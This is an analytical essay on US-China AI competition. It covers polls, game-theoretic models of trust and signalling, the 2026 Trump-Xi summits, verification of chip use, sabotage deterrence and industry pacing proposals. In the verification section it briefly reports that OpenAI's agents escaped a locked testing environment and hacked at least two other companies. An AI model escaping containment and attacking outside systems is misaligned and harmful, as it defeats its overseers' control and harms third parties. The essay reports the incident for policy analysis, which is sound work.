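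Wording can change poll results as much as party affiliation does. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57 percent of 1,007 likely voters preferred banning a local data center to allowing one without AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent preferred a ban to allowing one with safeguards. Answers to a question about slowing AI could shift just as much depending on whether the alternative was an American lead, a dangerous race or a verified mutual limit.

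The share of people who hold a belief also does not show how likely each of them thinks it is to be true. The 79 percent of Chinese respondents who see containment could each be nearly certain of an American race or only mildly inclined to expect one. To compare beliefs with the trust threshold, pollsters would have to ask each person for a probability.

### From the public to the few who decide

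Even perfect polls of the public would not show what leaders believe. In September 2026, when 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, President Trump rejected a slowdown. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that two-thirds disapproved of his handling of AI. Slightly fewer than half considered competing with China highly important, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

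Public opinion can still affect a leader's payoffs. A president has more to lose by holding back alone if voters would punish him or her for falling behind. In China, 85 percent of the CISS respondents supported trade countermeasures against the United States, so Xi would probably face little public objection to retaliating against American chip controls. But public opinion doesn't show what the leaders expect from each other.

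Evidence about officials is much thinner and comes mostly from speeches, policy documents and expert essays, whose authors know that foreigners may read them. Rendall and colleagues say only that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public."

Chinese experts write about the danger of a race. One essay from CISS calls the race narrative misleading because supply chains, talent and open-source research still connect the two countries, and warns that the narrative creates incentives at odds with safety. Another CISS essay argues that China has repeatedly shown it is open to talks on AI safety, and that Chinese and American experts still discuss the risks seriously. These essays are good evidence that such views are acceptable among prominent scholars in Beijing, but weaker evidence of how common the views are,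 since an institute that takes part in dialogue with Americans has reason to emphasize them.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many more statements, including a warning that AI could eventually replace humanity and cause its extinction. MIRI, an American research institute, looked for encouraging signs, so its collection cannot show what share of Chinese experts agree. A better study would take every article on advanced AI from a fixed set of Chinese journals over several years. Readers who did not know the study's purpose would record whether each article treated AGI as a goal or a danger, and whether it expected the United States to race. Any difference between articles for domestic officials and those for foreigners would also be informative.

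### Pluralistic ignorance

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think most others reject it. Suppose 70 of 100 advisers to a government favor a mutual limit on AI, but each guesses that only 30 do. No one proposes the limit for fear of looking naive, and their silence reinforces everyone's guess. Publishing an anonymous survey could correct the misunderstanding without changing anyone's opinion of AI or of the rival.

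To show pluralistic ignorance, researchers must ask the same people what they think and what they believe others think. None of the polls above reports both, so even a majority for slowing down does not establish pluralistic ignorance in either country.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly said they agreed with Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. Their response doesn't necessarily show pluralistic ignorance breaking down, since Amodei and Demis Hassabis had both openly supported a joint pause in January. Company leaders may instead have lacked a way to act on this view, or may not have believed one another.

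Most officials in each government might favor mutual restraint but think that most officials in the other do not. Correcting this mistake would help more than correcting officials' beliefs about their own colleagues, because it would directly change what each government expects of its rival. It would not help if the officials who make the decisions were among the minority who do not favor restraint.

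### A survey of the people who matter

A better survey would put the same questions to officials, their advisers, company executives, AI researchers and scholars of international relations in both countries. Parallel surveys are possible, at least for the public. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed attitudes to military AI among 1,000 people in each of nine places, including the United States and China.

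The questions should name a specific limit, such as a ban on training AI above a certain size without outside safety tests. Each respondent would rate four outcomes from 0 to 100: both countries keep to the limit, only the rival does, only the respondent's country does, or neither does. The respondent would then estimate the chance that the rival would keep to the limit if the respondent's country did.

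Suppose an American official rates mutual restraint at 80, racing alone at 70, mutual racing at 40 and holding back alone at 10. Her trust threshold, the chance of Chinese restraint above which she favors restraint herself, is 30/(10 + 30), or 75 percent. If she puts that chance at 55 percent, she will favor racing even though she likes mutual restraint best. An ordinary poll about staying ahead would not distinguish her from people who want to win whatever China does.

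An American respondent would also guess the average answers of her Chinese counterparts and her American colleagues. Comparing the guesses with the real answers would measure misperception between the countries and pluralistic ignorance within each. A small payment for accurate guesses might discourage posturing.

Finally, the researchers could vary what people read before they answer. Some would read that the rival had paused a large project for safety reasons, others that it had made a technical advance, and the rest would read nothing. If people who read about the pause thought the rival was more likely to show restraint, and were more willing to hold back themselves, that would support the idea that expectations drive the race. The answers of those who read about the advance would show whether people treat capability as evidence of intention.

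Earlier experiments give only partial evidence of how information changes beliefs about the rival. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, which reports an early American experiment on messages about an arms race, recommended testing how accurate information about each country's capabilities affects opinion. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an experiment in which some of 42 people from an online group imagined a Chinese AI breakthrough before estimating the chance of cooperation between the two countries. Their estimates may have been higher, as the title suggests, but the sample was tiny and unrepresentative. CISS gave some of its Chinese respondents trade news that varied in tone. Those who read negative news rated the United States at 35 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who read nothing and 50 for those who read neutral news. A short text can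 therefore change general feelings about a rival, but the experiment did not ask whether the United States would slow down on AI.

Serving officials might refuse to take part or repeat their government's position. Retired officials and outside advisers would be easier to reach, but they may be more open to cooperation with the rival country than serving officials are, especially if researchers recruit them through meetings between the two countries' experts. The survey could check for this by asking former officials what they believed in office and comparing their answers with records from that time, where those are public.

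## Reassurance through talks and costly signals

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that players in a stag hunt should disregard each other's promises to cooperate. If he is right, promising restraint won't help two governments that race because each expects the other to. In the first stag hunt table, a state that plans to hold back gets 4 if its rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races. A state that plans to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if the rival races. Either way, the state does better when its rival holds back, so it has a reason to promise restraint whatever it plans to do, and the rival learns nothing from the promise.

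Promises helped in Charness's experiment, but the students knew each other's payoffs. Governments also have to wonder whether their rival wants mutual restraint. Surprisingly, this extra doubt can help make talk informative.

### Hawks and doves

Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* adds cheap talk, meaning non-binding statements that don't directly affect payoffs, to a game in which each state knows only its own cost of arming. Without talk, a few types that would race whatever the other state did can set off fear that spreads until every type races. With talk, both states simultaneously announce "dove" or "hawk" and then choose whether to race.

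Baliga and Sjöström prove that if peaceable states say "dove" and aggressive ones say "hawk," the result is always a race. A state that said "hawk" would reveal that it was inclined to race, and its rival would race in self-defense. Aggressive states would therefore say "hawk" only if saying "dove" would not prevent a race either.

Their solution has three groups of types:

- **Very tough** types have the lowest costs of racing. They say dove and then race.
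- **Fairly tough** types have somewhat higher costs. They say hawk, then hold back if the rival also said hawk and race if it said dove.
- **Normal** types have the highest costs. They say dove, then hold back if the rival also said dove and race if it said hawk.

| | **Rival is very tough** | **Rival is fairly tough** | **Rival is normal** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Very tough state** | Both race | Both race | Only the very tough state races |
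| **Fairly tough state** | Both race | Both hold back | Both race |
| **Normal state** | Only the rival races | Both race | Both hold back |

In the earlier example, costs are uniformly distributed from 0 to 8, and a state loses d = 10 if it holds back against a racer and gains μ = 0.5 if it races alone. With talk, there is an equilibrium in which states with costs below 1.46 are very tough, those with costs between 1.46 and 3.13 are fairly tough, and the rest are normal. Both states then hold back 41 percent of the time, both race 36 percent of the time, and in the remaining cases a very tough state races while a normal one holds back.

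The results improve as μ falls and dominant-strategy types become rarer.

| μ | Dominant-strategy types | Very tough | Fairly tough | Normal | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 18% | 21% | 61% | 41% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 6% | 2% | 92% | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.01% | 2% | 0.6% | 97% | 95% |

They prove this in their Theorem 2. When the multiplier condition holds, a race is certain without talk, but talk can bring its probability as close to zero as you like if dominant-strategy types are rare enough.

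Talk works by stopping fear from spreading from one type of state to the next. When μ is 0.5 and both states have said dove, each knows that its rival is not fairly tough. It puts the chance that the rival is very tough, and will therefore race, at 23 percent. At those odds, racing is worthwhile only for states with a cost below 2.69. Fear could spread further only through types with costs just above 1.46, and those types have all said hawk.

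### Why each type keeps to its message

A state can send a message meant for another type. The table shows the expected payoffs of three strategies for states with different costs, again with μ at 0.5.

| Cost of racing | Say dove, then race | Say hawk, then do as the rival will | Say dove, then hold back if the rival said dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very tough) | **−0.70** | −0.79 | −2.03 |
| 2 (fairly tough) | −1.70 | **−1.58** | −2.24 |
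| 6 (normal) | −5.70 | −4.75 | **−3.07** |

A very tough state mainly wants its rival to show restraint. The chance that the rival does so is 61 percent if the state says "dove" and 21 percent if it says "hawk".

A fairly tough state cares most about matching its rival. If it said "dove", it would have to choose between racing against everyone and risking a loss of 10 against a very tough state that had also said "dove". If it says "hawk", a race is more likely, but it then knows exactly what its rival will do.

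A normal state loses so much from racing that it accepts the risk of exploitation to avoid most races. Talks leave it better off than the −6 it would get by racing without them, and they also benefit every other type.

Baliga and Sjöström show that in any equilibrium where talk sometimes prevents a race, governments whose dominant strategy is to race sometimes do so alone, against peaceful rivals. This could be avoided only if those governments revealed their intentions, and they have no reason to. A government that enters talks on AI should therefore expect some chance of deception even when the talks are worthwhile.

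### The limits of cheap talk

The result does not carry over to a prisoner's dilemma. If both states are known to prefer racing whatever the other does, neither cares about matching its rival, so no type has a reason to say "hawk". Each would say whatever was most likely to make its rival hold back, and then race. The rival would race too, regardless of what it heard. So if both governments think a lead in AI is worth more than mutual restraint, talking about their intentions will not slow them down.

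Even in a stag hunt, the states can ignore each other's messages, and if each expects the other to do so, every type races as before. Baliga and Sjöström point out that cheap talk also can't fix the false alarms in Schelling's model of surprise attack, because those come from unreliable warnings rather than doubts about what the other side wants.

They find counterparts to the three groups in diplomatic history. Britain was a sincere dove in 1912, when it tried to stop a battleship race with Germany. Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but the Germans took a hawkish stance and the race went on. Hitler was an insincere dove in 1935, when he signed an accord limiting the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one. President Ronald Reagan acted as a hawk, calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire", but later concluded successful arms control agreements with it. These labels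 are easy to assign in hindsight. In 1935 the British knew they could not judge Hitler's true strength, and they decided that trusting him was worth the risk.

### What makes a signal costly enough

A state can also show its intentions by doing something that a hostile state would not do. In one equilibrium of Kydd's model of the spiral, a state that doesn't build weapons proves that it isn't greedy. This works because a greedy state loses more by going without weapons than a state that only wants security does.

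A costly gesture is not enough to reassure a rival if an honest state and a deceiver would lose the same amount by making it. Suppose two states are racing, each gets 2, and a gesture by one will convince the other to hold back. If the first state is honest and has the stag-hunt payoffs, it will then hold back too and get 4, a gain of 2. If it is a deceiver with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, it will keep racing and get 5, a gain of 3. The deceiver gains more from being trusted, so if both would lose the same amount, it will make any gesture that the honest state would make. To be convincing, a gesture has to make an honest state lose less than 2 and a deceiver lose more than 3.

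Postponing a large training run might have this property, because a state that wants a lead loses more from the delay than one that would be content with mutual restraint. The honest state still takes a risk. If the gesture has only a 50 percent chance of persuading the rival, the honest state should accept a loss of no more than 1 to make it.

### Four ways to demonstrate restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the theory of costly signals to a different problem, the risk that a rival fearing for its survival might start a war to stop the United States from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest suppose that AI might provide this advantage, which they define as the ability to get one's way across all forms of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They define restraint as not using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival.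 A state could keep that promise while developing AI as fast as possible, so the paper is not about restraint in development, but the two are connected. If China were confident that an American lead would not endanger it, it would be less afraid of falling behind and would need less trust to hold back.

They compare four kinds of signal, which differ in when the state pays. The examples below draw on their proposals.

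| Signal | When the state pays | AI example | How an aggressive state could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | The president publicly promises never to use AI against another country's sovereignty | Break the promise once nobody can punish it |
| Sunk costs | Immediately, whatever it does later | The government pays for research to make AI systems refuse to help violate sovereignty | Pay, and use the advantage anyway |
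| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | The government commits to funding that research every year | Keep paying until it has the advantage |
| Reducible costs | Immediately, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | The country keeps many of its AI chips abroad, where the host can seize them | Take the chips back by force, or accept their loss |

In their model, one state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive and sends a signal. Its rival then decides whether to attack. If there is no war, the first state obtains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Suppose each side would lose 30 in a war and an aggressive state would gain 50 by using its advantage. A restrained state would accept a loss of up to 30 to avoid war, while an aggressive one would accept up to 80, because it also wants the 50. The rival therefore cannot use sunk costs or installment costs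 to tell the two apart, just as it cannot use the gesture that is equally costly for both.

Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they change the state's later incentives. If using the advantage carried a penalty of at least 50, even an aggressive state would refrain, so its rival would not need to know whether it was aggressive.

But such a penalty may be hard to create. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if the country gained from it, and other countries might have no way to punish a dominant state. Reducible costs don't depend on anyone's disapproval, but a quantity of chips that seems enormous today could be trivial to a country made far richer by advanced AI. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Chips held abroad might do more to support restraint in development, since a state that broke its promise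 would lose some of the computing power it needed to race.

They also describe a type shift problem, in which the government that made the promise changes its mind or loses office. Suppose the rival would lose 30 from a war and 100 from being dominated. It will attack if it sees more than a 30 percent chance that a now-restrained government will become aggressive, unless the penalty for breaking the promise would deter an aggressive government too.

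Signals can also backfire. New rules on AI weapons might suggest that the United States was close to having them, and a government that shows it can bind itself may face demands for further commitments. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about modest measures when the rival is unsure of the threat. With the same costs, suppose a rival sees a 40 percent chance that AI will give the United States a decisive advantage and an 80 percent chance that it would then use it. The combined risk is 32 percent, enough to justify an attack. If a modest measure lowers the second figure to 70 percent, the combined risk falls to 28 percent and the rival does better to wait.

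### Three summits in 2026

In 2026, Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expected to meet a fourth time at the G20 summit in the United States.

At the first meeting, Xi emphasized a new framework of "constructive strategic stability". CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to extend the trade truce, prevent new tariffs and export controls, and gain time. Wanting stability is weak evidence of China's intentions on AI, because a government that was behind and planned to race would also want time, and one that was ahead might welcome talks that kept its rival from hurrying.

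The September meeting produced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Each government published its own account. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American account from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese account appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

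| | **American text** | **Chinese text** |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

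Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general. According to Berkowitz, the White House said both sides had agreed to use it, yet the Chinese text uses a different term. The two governments probably mean the same thing. But researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the term did not cover an ordinary model.

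The larger problem is that neither text defines an incident. In November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If an AI system from one country disrupted a hospital in the other, the two governments could disagree in good faith about whether the first country owed the second a warning.

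The texts agree closely in substance. The governments published them within a day of each other, which made it common knowledge that both had promised to talk. Neither text mentions limiting the development of AI or slowing it. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

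CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which could be useful if an AI incident looked like an attack.

### The understanding on military decisions

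In a speech on November 10, nine days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding.

After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the major achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

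His exact words can be read as two different rules. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but also that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A defense system that shot down incoming missiles without waiting for an operator would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Either rule goes further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons.

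The understanding does not show that the United States is now willing to accept limits on development. Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails when the leaders agreed on the incident channel in September, and his administration had already rejected global governance of AI. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". A government could keep humans in charge of all its missiles while racing to build superintelligence.

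### Which steps were costly or informative

The steps taken at the summits were mostly cheap.

| Step | Cost to a government that intends to race | What the rival can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a dialogue | Officials' time | Very little, since such a government would also agree to talk |
| Setting up an incident channel | Small until it has something to report | Little until somebody uses it |
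| Exchanging testing methods | Some, if the methods reveal what its own models can do | How seriously the other side tests, if it shares real methods |
| Keeping humans in military decisions | Small now, but larger if automated weapons prove faster | Little about the pace of development |

Steps that require little sacrifice can still matter. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, messages prevent races because different types of government prefer different messages. It is hard to see such a difference in the 2026 statements. Almost any government would endorse talks and human control, and Trump's competitive language may have been meant for voters as much as for Beijing. If every type of government would have signed the same texts, a government's type cannot be inferred from its signature.

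Three days before the leaders met, the United States issued a new restriction on Chinese companies' remote access to chips. The restriction was a costlier step than the dialogue because it imposed real costs on American suppliers, but it was evidence that the United States wanted to stay ahead. A Chinese official would have had good reason to pay more attention to it than to the dialogue.

The incident channel could become the most informative of the summit measures. A government that reports a serious accident in its own laboratories reveals information about its capabilities and invites criticism, which a government racing in secret would especially want to avoid. Suppose American officials think there is a 50 percent chance that China is willing to hold back. They think China would report a serious accident 80 percent of the time if it were willing to hold back, and 20 percent of the time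 if it were determined to race. A report should then raise their estimate from 50 to 80 percent. If they discovered an accident that China had not reported, their estimate should fall to 20 percent.

Aumann's objection also applies when an incident harms the other country. If a government's AI system attacked foreign computers, the government would call it an accident whether or not it had ordered the attack. The claim would be more convincing if it came with technical details that helped the victim stop the attack, since a deliberate attacker would not want to reveal them.

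Progress since the summits has been hard to see. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on November 28 that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. It is also unclear whether officials held the separate AI dialogue session that the September texts had led people to expect in November. At the fourth meeting, the governments could publish a single agreed definition of an incident in both languages. This would require almost no sacrifice and would reduce the risk of misunderstanding, but to show that it was willing to slow down, a government would have to offer something that a racing government would hate to give up.

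## Verification, conditional commitments and penalties

Talks are meant to make a state more confident that its rival will hold back, but policy can also lower the confidence it needs. In the first stag hunt table (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0), a state should hold back only if it believes there is at least a 2/3 chance that its rival will too. That threshold falls if betrayal harms the victim less or benefits the cheater less.

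| Policy | T | S | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Early detection | 3 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| Penalty for racing alone | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 1/5 |

Early detection raises S because the victim can start racing before it has fallen far behind. It should also lower T, since the cheater has less time to benefit from its lead. If the victim notices a quarter of the way through the contest, and both sides get the mutual-racing payoff for the rest, the victim ends up with 1.5 and the cheater with 2.25 (a quarter of 3 plus three quarters of 2). The threshold is then 22 percent.

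A quick enough response to cheating even turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If T is 5, a cheater whose rival responds after a quarter of the contest gets 2.75, less than the 4 from mutual restraint. Cheating remains worse than mutual restraint as long as the rival responds before two thirds of the contest is over. But this assumes that a head start brings no lasting advantage. If a few weeks of secret racing could win the contest, detection would come too late to deter cheating.

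### What inspectors can check

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to inspect. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by forcing companies to be more transparent (Axios' *First look* (2026)). *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centers that countries could declare to each other. It also estimates that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

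If these figures are roughly right, money is not the obstacle, but they are for a system that nobody has built. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

How quickly a state could detect cheating depends on what the cheater does. A large data center takes a long time to build, so a rival should have plenty of warning of a new one. Switching an existing data center from serving customers to training a new model would take much less time, and the building would look the same from outside. Inspectors would need monitoring devices on the chips or people in the laboratory to notice the switch.

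Investigating even a public incident takes time. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation five weeks later, on August 26. Five weeks is a large part of the lead between two rivals only three months apart.

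*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous research. The limit on scale is much easier to verify, because chips are easier to inspect than research ideas and a small team can work out a better training method without a large data center.

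Kokotajlo's group argues that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the projects that countries declare. That depends on how much the declared projects slow down. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed to build a given system by three quarters each year, then in a little over three years a secret project with 1 percent of today's computing power could build a system that now requires all of it. Declared projects using the same algorithms would still be far ahead, but they might not be if they had paused, so a smaller secret project could defeat a stricter agreement.

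Inspectors will also make mistakes. If they catch only half of all violations early, S averages 0.75 and the threshold is 56 percent instead of 33. False alarms can turn mutual restraint into a race that neither side wanted. If that happened a fifth of the time, R would fall from 4 to 3.6, and the threshold with early detection would rise from 33 to 45 percent. More sensitive inspections would catch more cheating but would probably cause more false alarms.

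The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes jointly develop the technical capacity for them. Starting early makes sense even for a government that does not yet want a limit, because without tested equipment it could not quickly negotiate a verifiable one.

### Commitments that bind only if the rival joins

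A state that fears holding back alone can promise to observe a limit once its rival accepts it too. If such promises are binding, the two states face the following choice.

| | **B signs** | **B refuses** |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| **A refuses** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Signing a conditional commitment can't leave a state worse off, because if its rival refuses, it races as it would have anyway. A state doesn't need to trust its rival's intentions, even in a prisoner's dilemma, since neither side can race while the other is restrained. A state would refuse only if it preferred a mutual race to mutual restraint or doubted that the promises would bind. Both states refusing is still an equilibrium, even though neither would lose by signing.

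The condition protects a state against a rival that openly stays out, but the risk returns if the promises may not bind, because a rival can sign and then cheat. Once both have signed, each can comply or cheat in secret, and the payoffs are again those of the first stag hunt table. Without detection or penalties, the trust threshold returns to 2/3.

A state could do something similar legally by withdrawing from the agreement. It could spend the years of the agreement building data centers for permitted uses, then leave and race from a stronger position. A notice period would help only if inspections continued until it ended.

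The AI Futures Project's plan is meant to remove this advantage by making progress reversible. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing power its rival had added since signing. Each side might hold kill switches for the other's chips, or each might build its data centers where the other could destroy them without killing anyone. The United States would build in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build in Canada.

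This would return both sides to roughly the hardware they had when they signed, but researchers would remember what they had learned, and a country could keep copies of its trained models elsewhere. Patell and Guest's proposal to keep chips abroad as a costly signal has the same limitation.

A conditional offer must also be worth accepting. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Suppose the proposed deal is worth only 2.5 to China. Racing alone is worth 3, so China would race even if it fully trusted the United States to hold back. If American restrictions cost China 1 whenever it raced, its payoff would fall to 2 from racing alone (T) and to 1 when both race (P). China would then hold back if it were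 at least 2/3 confident that the United States would too.

Restrictions can work as a penalty for racing only if the United States would lift them, or not impose them, if China joined an agreement on restraint. If they stayed in force whatever China did, they would make restraint less attractive as well as racing. American proposals are not always clear on this point. Amodei wants coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", and Anthropic has argued that engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed if the United States keeps its advantage in computing power. Beijing has less reason to accept a limit that preserves that advantage.

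### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a harsher penalty called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary, any state that aggressively pursued AI dominance would face the threat of preventive sabotage. The threat lowers T, because a racing state might lose its data centers before it could benefit from its lead. Successful sabotage would also raise S by protecting the state that had held back.

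A state can only sabotage a project it has detected. Sabotage also requires both sides to agree on what counts as aggressive pursuit. If Washington thought a very large training run was ordinary commerce and Beijing thought it was a bid for dominance, Beijing would see an attack on it as deterrence, while Washington would see unprovoked aggression.

The threat can also add to the fear it is supposed to control. To make the threat credible, a state has to prepare ways into its rival's networks or power supply, and it could use them even if the rival was holding back. The rival might respond by hiding or fortifying its data centers, as it would if it were planning to race. Suppose the threat cuts T from 3 to 2, but the risk of a mistaken attack lowers a restrained state's payoff by an average of 1, so that R falls to 3 and S to −1. If P stays at 2, the threshold is 75 percent, so restraint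 requires more trust than it did without the threat.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible if states cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. They still allow for carefully designed deterrence alongside cooperation. The design matters because sabotage that both sides have agreed to in advance, against empty buildings in a third country, is less likely to start a war than a surprise attack on a rival's territory.

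Kill switches could give each side a reason to act first, because a side that could turn off its rival's chips while keeping its own running would immediately gain a large lead. The switches would have to disable both sides' new chips together and be impossible for anyone else to trigger. Semafor reports a more basic objection from people who want faster AI development and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Better switches would not resolve this objection, because these people disagree about the payoffs.

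### When more than two must hold back

Suppose five companies are developing advanced AI and any one of them could spoil the others' restraint. If a company's trust threshold is 2/3 and its four rivals decide independently, it must be about 90 percent sure that each will hold back, because 0.90 to the fourth power is about 2/3. If it is only 2/3 sure of each, the chance that all four hold back is about 20 percent.

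| Policy | Chance that all four must reach | Confidence needed in each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 90% |
| Penalty for racing alone | 50% | 84% |
| Early detection | 33% | 76% |
| Both | 20% | 67% |

With both policies in place, a company with four rivals needs about as much confidence in each of them as a state with one rival needs when neither policy is in place.

The assumption of independence makes a large difference. If the same enforceable law binds all five companies, each mainly has to trust the government to enforce it. Leicht says that if even one major developer defected from a voluntary slowdown, "we still face almost as much risk." He therefore thinks the government would have to write any industry agreement into law.

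Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is much more pessimistic. He argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons were, because verification is impossible, entry is easy, and civilian and military uses are inseparable. His claim about verification is too strong if most of the relevant chips are in data centers that countries could declare, although it applies better to research. His framework also requires that defecting be the better choice whatever others do. That assumes a prisoner's dilemma, so the framework cannot show that AI competition is one.

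A blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, gives some evidence of self-fulfilling expectations inside AI companies (translated in Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu, who expects AI to match his own skills within a year, wrote that if he slowed the work down, other companies' models "would develop all the same", so he had no choice but to join the arms race. He also said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI available to everyone. Verification might persuade him that American companies had slowed down, but not that they would share what they built.

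### What AI workers and companies have proposed

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). By September, almost 1,400 people had signed.

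The open letter from frontier lab employees asked for the ability to slow down, so people who thought a slowdown was premature could sign it too. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI endorsing the aim and saying that the world might need to pace AI development at some point. A public list of names lets employees see how many people at rival companies share their concern, though most of these employees do not decide how fast their company goes.

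Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for a slowdown, citing AI's growing role in building its own successors and the escape of OpenAI's agents. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, as some banks do with government supervisors. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

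Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that such evaluators could make pacing easier to sustain by revealing progress before a model's release. But they would reassure Beijing only if Chinese officials believed them, and Washington would want the same access in China.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, proposes legislation and rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes the main provisions. Companies would assess a model's risks when training or internal use began. The government or licensed testers could block training as well as releases. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one.

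Amodei suggested a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of only 14 days. This resembles a conditional commitment, in which a company accepts a small risk alone and a larger one once its rivals are bound too. But Anthropic calls its voluntary steps experiments, so a competitor cannot count on them to last. Fourteen days is also much shorter than the five weeks between OpenAI's disclosure and METR's report. Because safety research can continue during the wait, evaluators would have to judge which of those studies also made future models more capable.

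Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei pointed out that this is a long time when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. Investors may have liked the prospect of regulation or been reacting to something else, but the rise could make a skeptical rival doubt that the delay was much of a sacrifice.

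The US government has shown that it can restrict AI companies. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). But a ban on selling a model is easier to enforce than a rule about how a company uses the model in its own laboratory.

### Critics and the antitrust suit

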